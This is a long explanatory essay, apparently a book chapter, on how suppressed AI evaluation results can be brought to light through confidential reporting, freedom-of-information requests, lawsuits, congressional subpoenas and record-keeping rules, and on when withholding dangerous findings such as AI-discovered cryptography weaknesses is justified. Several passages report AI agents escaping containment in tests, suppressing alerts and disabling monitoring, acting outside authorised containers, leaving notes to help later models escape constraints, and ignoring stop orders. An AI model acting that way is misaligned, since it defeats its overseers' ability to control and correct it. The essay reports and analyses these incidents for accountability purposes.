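NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that pilots trust the system but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes, since flying became much safer over the same decades partly because of better aircraft, warning systems and training. Reports can also fail to prompt action. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had already reported close calls with helicopters there, and investigators later counted 85 especially close encounters in just over three years.

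AI lacks several of the conditions that make NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots work. Pilots mainly feared the FAA, which could offer them leniency, whereas AI employees mainly fear their employers. NASA can also publish useful details without identifying the reporter, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and many airlines fly similar aircraft. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of a containment failure could reveal both the developer and the employee. Developers may also treat their test methods as trade secrets.

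An independent body could still collect reports from several developers and publish them in batches, without names or exact dates. The law would have to protect insiders from their employers when they report, and require the body to publish even when only one company had a failure. Readers could then learn that a model had escaped in 4 of 50 trials, but they probably couldn't tell whose model it was.

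## Forcing documents out through courts, information requests and legislatures

The only record of a failed containment test may be in a regulator's files or on a developer's server. If nobody inside will release it, outsiders can sometimes force its disclosure. Anyone can send a freedom-of-information request to a government agency, someone who sues a developer can demand its documents, and a legislature can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify.

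| | Information request | Lawsuit | Legislative subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Almost anyone | The parties to the case | Usually a committee's majority |
| Who must answer | Government bodies | Mainly the other side | Companies, officials and private citizens |
| Common grounds for refusal | Internal deliberation, trade secrets, national security | Legal privilege, excessive breadth | No legislative purpose, constitutional rights |
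| Who sees the documents first | The requester | The opposing lawyers | Committee members and staff |

### Requests to government agencies

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a request to a federal agency can go through five steps:

1. The requester describes the records well enough for the agency's staff to find them.
2. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, or 30 in unusual cases, such as a very large search.
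3. It releases the records but can withhold exempt passages. If it can reasonably separate those from the rest, it must release the rest.
4. The requester can appeal to the agency's leadership, which has another 20 working days.
5. The requester can then sue, and the agency has to justify what it withheld. If the agency missed its first deadline, the requester can sue without appealing.

Agencies often miss these deadlines. According to the Justice Department, they received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 fiscal year and ended it with a backlog of roughly 267,000. A complicated request can take many months, and a lawsuit over one can take years.

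If a journalist asked NIST for its unpublished report on the 2024 testing exercise in Arlington, NIST could cite the exemption for internal deliberation, which protects drafts and advice so that officials can speak frankly before a decision. This exemption generally doesn't cover plain facts, so the journalist could argue for the number of successful attacks even if NIST withheld its recommendations. Since 2016, agencies have also been able to withhold deliberative material only if they foresee some harm from releasing it. The protection ends after 25 years.

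A separate exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019, when it ruled that an agency doesn't have to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. If a developer customarily keeps its test results private and gives them to the government in confidence, officials can probably withhold them. But the exemption covers only information the government obtained from someone else, so it may not protect results from tests that government staff ran.

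Agencies can also withhold properly classified information, and judges usually defer to them about what would endanger national security. Sometimes an agency refuses even to confirm that a record exists, which leaves the requester with little to challenge.

FOIA doesn't apply to private companies, so a request can obtain a developer's document only if a federal agency has a copy. State laws have similar limits, and California has exempted the incident reports that developers file under SB 53 from its public records law.

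### The fluoride report

The National Toxicology Program, part of the US health department, spent years reviewing research on fluoride and children's intelligence. It released drafts for outside review in 2019 and 2020 and planned to publish a revised report on May 18, 2022, but did not publish it that day.

Campaigners against water fluoridation were already suing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the judge had paused their case partly to wait for the review. They used FOIA to get internal emails, one of which stated that the assistant secretary for health had put the report on hold. The judge restarted the case in October 2022. Under an agreement in the lawsuit, the program posted the May 2022 text and reviewers' comments on March 15, 2023.

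The final report came out 17 months later with its main conclusion intact. The program concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of drinking water tend to have lower IQs. The recommended level in US water is 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the program found too little evidence to judge whether that amount affects IQ.

Officials had some reason for caution, since readers could easily assume that a finding about high exposure applied to ordinary tap water, and government reviewers had disputed parts of the analysis. But the program could have published the report with a prominent warning and the reviewers' objections. The emails are good evidence that a senior official stopped the release, but they don't establish why.

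An information request alone might not have been enough, because the health department could have called the report a draft and withheld it as deliberative. The campaigners already had a lawsuit in which the report mattered, and knew the report existed and when it was due. Someone looking for an unannounced AI evaluation would usually have neither advantage.

### How lawsuits produce documents

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can send the other a list of the documents it wants. Under the federal rules, the other side normally has 30 days to respond. It can object that a request is too broad or that the documents are privileged. If it claims privilege, it must describe the documents it withholds so that its opponent can challenge the claim. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides, and can penalise a party that disobeys. Defendants often ask the judge to dismiss the case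 first, which can delay the exchange of documents.

The public usually can't read the documents that the parties to a lawsuit exchange. Early in a case, the judge often issues a protective order that lets each side mark documents as confidential and limits their use to the lawsuit. A company can therefore give thousands of internal emails to the opposing lawyers without the emails becoming public.

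A document is more likely to become public once a lawyer files it with the court as evidence. Courts presume that such filings are open, so a company must ask the judge to seal one. In California's federal courts, it needs "compelling reasons" to seal material that bears on the substance of the case. Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but avoiding embarrassment alone is not enough. A weaker standard applies to filings about side disputes, such as which documents a party must hand over. The judge can later unseal a filing, and journalists can intervene to request that.

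If the parties settle before anyone files the important documents in court, the public may never see them. The settlement may also require the plaintiff to stay silent and the lawyers to return or destroy their copies. Government lawyers can instead insist on publication, as the states did with the tobacco papers.

### Meta's study of people who left Facebook

In November 2025 a federal court in California unsealed a brief by school districts suing Meta, which owns Facebook, and other social media companies. The brief described a 2020 project called Mercury, in which Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook. According to the brief, those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

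The school districts alleged that Meta then ended the project and hid the result. They quoted an employee who had compared staying silent to tobacco companies keeping quiet about the harm of cigarettes. Meta replied that it had stopped the work because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that the participants who felt better had already believed Facebook was bad for them, so their expectations could explain the result. He also said the full record would show that Meta had spent more than a decade listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers.

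Stone's objection is plausible, because people who leave Facebook know they have left. But Meta could have published the result with that caveat. In 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues published an experiment with the same weakness, in which leaving Facebook for four weeks slightly improved people's wellbeing. It would help to know whether Meta had also abandoned studies with similar flaws but favorable results.

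One side chose the quotations in the brief, and the documents they came from were still sealed when it came out. Meta opposed unsealing them, saying the school districts' request was too broad. The public learned of the project five years after it took place and at first could not check whether the quotations were fair.

### What California's suit against OpenAI could reveal

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later the state sued, alleging among other things that OpenAI had obstructed the investigation.

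The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. By early December the only reported step was the filing of the complaint on November 16, so no judge had ruled on the allegations or ordered OpenAI to produce anything. If the case survives an attempt to dismiss it, the state can demand documents under a judge's supervision. The most useful would be:

- a list of the 80 or more occasions on which OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of agents in testing, with the date it discovered each one
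- warnings from staff, and the executives' replies
- OpenAI's internal safety policies and records of whether it followed them, because the Attorney General of California alleges that it did not
- complete logs of what the agents did

OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesman as saying that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that volunteering such findings is risky, though the state accuses OpenAI of withholding far more than it volunteered.

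Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant and a court order changing OpenAI's practices. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting violations by the number of people misled, for example, could produce a much larger sum. A settlement might cost OpenAI little and keep most of the evidence out of court, unless the state insists on publishing it.

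### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

A member of Congress can write to a company, but the company has no general duty to answer. On August 10, 2026, House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security incidents. The letters contained 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help later models escape their constraints. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, members of the minority party can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

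OpenAI and Anthropic only partly answered Representative Greg Casar's questions. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complains that neither company released the logs he had asked for. Anthropic also did not say how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their authorised containers. Casar published both replies, so readers could at least see which questions the companies had avoided.

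Koch, citing a post by Representative Pat Ryan, writes that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. This is a critic's account of a lawmaker's complaint, and OpenAI may not yet have identified every incident when members first asked. But the California complaint contains a similar accusation, and OpenAI disclosed ten more incidents in September and October. Constantin reports that in late October the House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

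A committee with subpoena power can order the company to produce the logs. If the company refuses, the committee can recommend that the full chamber hold it in contempt. The chamber can then refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution or go to court to enforce the subpoena. In practice the department decides whether to prosecute, so an administration friendly to the company can decline to. Court enforcement can take years, and a House subpoena expires when that Congress ends. Congress can also detain someone who defies it, but hasn't done so since the 1930s.

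Trade secrecy doesn't by itself excuse a company from answering Congress. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over documents they put in the official record. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read out parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But a committee can keep what it receives private. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, privately answered lawmakers' questions about the chipmaker.

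*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They could then replace Casar's letters with subpoenas, though it is less clear which committee would issue them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders reportedly oppose new panels that would take over part of their work.

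AI incidents will also compete with other subjects for lawmakers' attention. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) lists investigations into subjects including the Epstein files, the Iran war and President Trump's business interests. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, and in late November many of those promises concerned Nvidia's chip sales to China. That month the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the government had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. A committee can therefore publish detailed records quickly when its chair wants to.

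### Knowing what to ask for

An information request or subpoena has to describe the documents it seeks, and a requester can't name a test they have never heard of.

A broad request can cover incidents that the requester doesn't know about. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests to OpenAI, including one for all documents about any other incident in which an OpenAI model broke into a computer, network or account. Another relies on a Reuters report that agents had left notes for future versions of themselves. The subpoena also demands earlier drafts, which could show whether managers softened a finding.

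But OpenAI can object that such broad requests are too burdensome, and negotiating narrower ones may take months. The subpoena also asks OpenAI to identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those people could be valuable witnesses, but some may have spoken up only because they expected their names to stay inside the company.

### Keeping the records

Retention rules set how long an organisation must ordinarily keep certain records. US agencies may destroy records only as approved schedules allow. Companies have no equivalent general duty, and SB 53's requirement to keep unredacted safety documents for five years doesn't clearly cover the raw records of every failed test.

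A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that may be relevant to a dispute. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation, which may be well before either begins. It must then tell the relevant employees to keep such material and switch off automatic deletion.

If a party to a federal lawsuit loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can order steps to repair the damage. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in an antitrust case, because it let staff decide whether to keep messages that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. Destroying records to obstruct a federal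 investigation is a crime.

Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to preserve anything relevant. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must describe it and explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. The explanation can't recover the document, but it gives investigators a name and a date to ask about. A legal hold at an AI developer should cover its agents' logs as well as staff emails, because the logs may be the only detailed evidence of what a model did, and they take up so much storage that engineers may routinely delete them.

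## When keeping a finding secret is justified

The records that a subpoena brings out may include a method that would help someone cause serious harm. Keeping that method back because it is dangerous is not suppression. But anyone who wants to bury an embarrassing result can call it dangerous, so the claim needs checking. The argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. The detail would let someone do serious harm that they couldn't do without it.
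2. Other people won't find it soon anyway.
3. Those who know it can keep it secret.
4. The delay gives people time to fix the problem.

If the first premise is false, there is no reason for secrecy. If the second or third is false, attackers get the detail anyway and secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. The fourth limits how long secrecy needs to last. Some dangers, such as a recipe for a deadly virus, may have no fix. Secrecy can still be worthwhile then, but only if the second and third premises stay true for as long as the danger lasts.

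### The undisclosed weaknesses in internet encryption

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, and the company explained both. On November 30 it also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the new encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

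The findings now in dispute are instead weaknesses in existing internet cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, and two other federal bodies announced that the discoveries existed. They said that some systems in use were affected but there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

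The companies found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so the discoveries are also evaluation results. The public can learn that a model is able to find such weaknesses without learning how to exploit them.

Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. On December 8 it denied that it was slowing technology down (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did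 not say whether it had asked for a pause.

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not mention a pause.

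### How well the four premises hold

Breaking encryption could cause serious harm, because the same few methods protect banking, messages and software updates. It is unclear how close anyone is to breaking them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. A rival with their method might be able to finish the work, which is a good reason to keep the method secret.

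Others probably won't take long to find the weaknesses. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months. Discoveries in cryptography used to stay secret longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the equivalent of RSA encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT invented it again in 1977. IBM knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it about 16 years later. AI will probably shorten these gaps, since a competitor with a similar model can run the same search.

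Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of June 2027, about seven months after the announcement. Suppose there is an even chance that someone else finds the method within m months, and the risk is the same every month. The chance that nobody has found it after seven months is then 2^(−7/m). The table shows this chance for three estimates of how far Chinese AI is behind.

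| Estimated gap | Whose estimate | Chance that nobody else has the method after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Unnamed forecasters, cited by a Reuters source | 20% |
| 6–9 months | Nic Carter, an investor | 45–58% |
| About 12 months | The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz | 67% |

These figures are rough, because a gap in general ability may not match the gap on one mathematical problem, and the companies made their discoveries some time before December. Even so, none of the three estimates makes it safe to assume that the method will stay secret until the two companies have protected themselves, and much of the internet will take longer to do so.

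The secret has been hard to keep since the government announced its existence. VandeHei writes that the private talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outsiders were working out the subject within days of the announcement. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred from NSA guidance that the target might be 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier then heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken".

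To a cryptographer, that word can simply mean that an attack is faster than the designers intended. The best publicly known attack on P-256 by ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster but still impractical. Without the number of steps, readers can't tell a theoretical advance from an emergency. The method has not leaked, as far as outsiders know, though intelligence officials fear China could steal it.

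The post-quantum standards offer a remedy because they rely on different mathematics, but people can prepare well only if they know what to replace first. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, notes that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, told organisations to speed up their move to the new standards but did not name the affected algorithms. He worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline. Naming the algorithms would tell attackers where to look, but that risk has shrunk now that so many people have guessed which ones they are. Moving to the new standards will not protect encrypted messages that a spy agency stores today and decrypts later.

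### Withholding a result and stopping the research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts caution about publishing attacks on systems in use, but objects to slowing the search for such attacks. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

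Stopping research also leaves nothing to disclose later, whereas a withheld result can come out when the danger has passed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, makes the best case for a pause. Nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed, and a halt at the three leading companies could gain between a few months and a year or two. He thinks this may be worth it if the consequences of a break are bad enough. But he also expects that defenders would no longer know what was about to fail, and that the risk would build up as models improved. Once the research resumed, it could then break systems quickly.

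A pause is harder to defend if it also covers the post-quantum replacements. On December 8, Grubbs (2026) reported in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that Anthropic had barred customers from using its models to find new ways to break widely used cryptography, including those standards. Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but concedes that it may block legitimate work in number theory and complexity theory. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that such limits could stifle independent research. The low percentage does little to allay that fear, because cryptographers are a tiny share of all users. The limits also make it harder for outsiders to test the standards that organizations are hurrying to adopt.

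*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) also argues for open research with responsible disclosure. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, says the government is right to decide how this work proceeds and who sees the results. Leaving the decision to the NSA alone is a problem because the agency gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret.

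### The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977–81

The NSA has tried to restrain cryptography research before. In July 1977 an employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional engineering society that papers at its coming conference might break arms export rules. The agency said he wrote on his own initiative. At the conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student.

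In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both within months after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then argued publicly for some form of control. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented from the recommendation even though the system was voluntary.

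Open research continued, and the public-key methods it produced became the basis of secure communication on the internet. Voluntary review didn't reliably keep papers secret. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, but someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The outcome counts against the NSA's position, though not conclusively. The agency may have lost intelligence when foreign governments adopted better codes, and outsiders can't measure that loss. The papers were also mostly about building secure systems, so this history supports open research more strongly than it supports publishing a working attack on systems people still use.

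### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections by the end of 2011, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It was the first time the board had asked for such cuts. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals delayed publication.

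The plan depended on giving the full methods to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. Officials could not find a practical and lawful way to do this, and many people had already seen the manuscripts. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

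The authors revised their papers and clarified the danger. Fouchier explained, for instance, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. In March the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out by the end of June. The researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

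No one is known to have misused the papers. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the skills to misuse them and someone could still do so years from now. The dispute shows that when a paper is partly redacted, there must be a working way to get the full version to trusted readers. It also shows that outsiders can debate a secret sensibly if they know roughly what it is. Everyone knew which virus was involved and what the teams had achieved, whereas cryptographers in December 2026 were arguing over rumours.

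### Deadlines that allow delay but prevent burial

Computer security researchers regularly face this problem. They usually handle it with coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected company about a flaw first and publishing after a fixed deadline. The company gets time to fix the flaw but can't stop publication by refusing to reply.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It can move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the remedy requires changing an established standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the company responsible for the software 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users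 can install the fix.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also announces each report within about a week. The announcements form something like a public register, which lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

By early 2022, companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021 under its standard deadline. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. The deadline probably helped, though companies were also getting better at security for other reasons.

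For the cryptography finding, 90 days from the government's announcement would be March 2, 2027, which is too soon for most organisations to have changed their encryption. The exception for established standards would justify a longer wait, but the wait still needs an end date. The companies could release the finding in stages, first the names of the affected algorithms, then the size of the speed-up, and finally the method. If the method was still too dangerous to publish on its release date, they would have to explain the delay publicly and set a new date.

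AI models have flaws that are harder to fix than a software bug. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, and retraining can remove one bad behaviour while leaving similar ones. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes for general-purpose AI:

- Researchers would use a standard report that gives the model's version, the behaviour, the policy it violates and the steps to reproduce it.
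- Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, including safety problems, and promise not to sue people who test in good faith.
- A shared centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

Adoption has been piecemeal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find flaws, published a legal safe harbour that its customers can adopt for good-faith AI research. It protects researchers from some legal threats, but it doesn't oblige a developer to let them publish. A shared centre is harder to set up because competitors would have to pay for it and trust it with information about their failures.

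In the stop-order test, the evaluators could publish the 12 failures at once and give the developer 90 days to deal with the prompts that caused them.

### Five tests for a claim of secrecy

These questions help separate justified secrecy from suppression:

- Is the finding's existence public? If not, nobody can question the decision to withhold it. In rare cases even the existence has to stay secret for a while, because it would tell attackers where to look.
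- Is only the dangerous detail missing? A redaction statement can help answer this.
- Is there an end date? Without one, a temporary delay can become permanent through neglect.
- Does someone independent hold the full text? An escrow holder, for example, could check the claim of danger.
- Would the same people have withheld an equally dangerous detail from a reassuring result?

The last question adapts Martin's double standard test, which should compare results that are equally dangerous to publish. The danger of the details explains why Anthropic published its harmless cryptography results and withheld the alarming ones, though this looks like a double standard. If a developer withholds its test prompts when a model fails, it should also withhold them when a model passes. If it would have announced that a model ignored 0 of 100 stop orders, it can't reasonably claim that a result of 12 is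 too dangerous to publish.

The table shows how the tests apply to the cryptography finding, the H5N1 papers in the form the board first wanted, and NIST's unpublished report on its 2024 testing exercise in Arlington.

| | Cryptography finding | H5N1 papers | NIST report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence public? | Yes, since December 2, 2026 | Yes | Only through participants and the press |
| Only dangerous detail missing? | No, the discovery dates are missing too | Yes | No, the whole report is missing |
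| End date? | None announced | None | None |
| Independent holder? | The government knows of it, but no neutral holder is known | Yes, the journals | None known |
| Equally dangerous detail withheld from a reassuring result? | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

The companies had little reason to bury the cryptography finding out of embarrassment, since it reflects well on their models and the flaws are in other people's mathematics. Leaving out the dates is the hardest part of the secrecy to justify. The dates might hint at how much work the discovery took, but they would also show how promptly the companies warned the government and how long the government waited to warn everyone else. Giving an approximate month for each step would reveal much less about the method and still let the public judge the delay.
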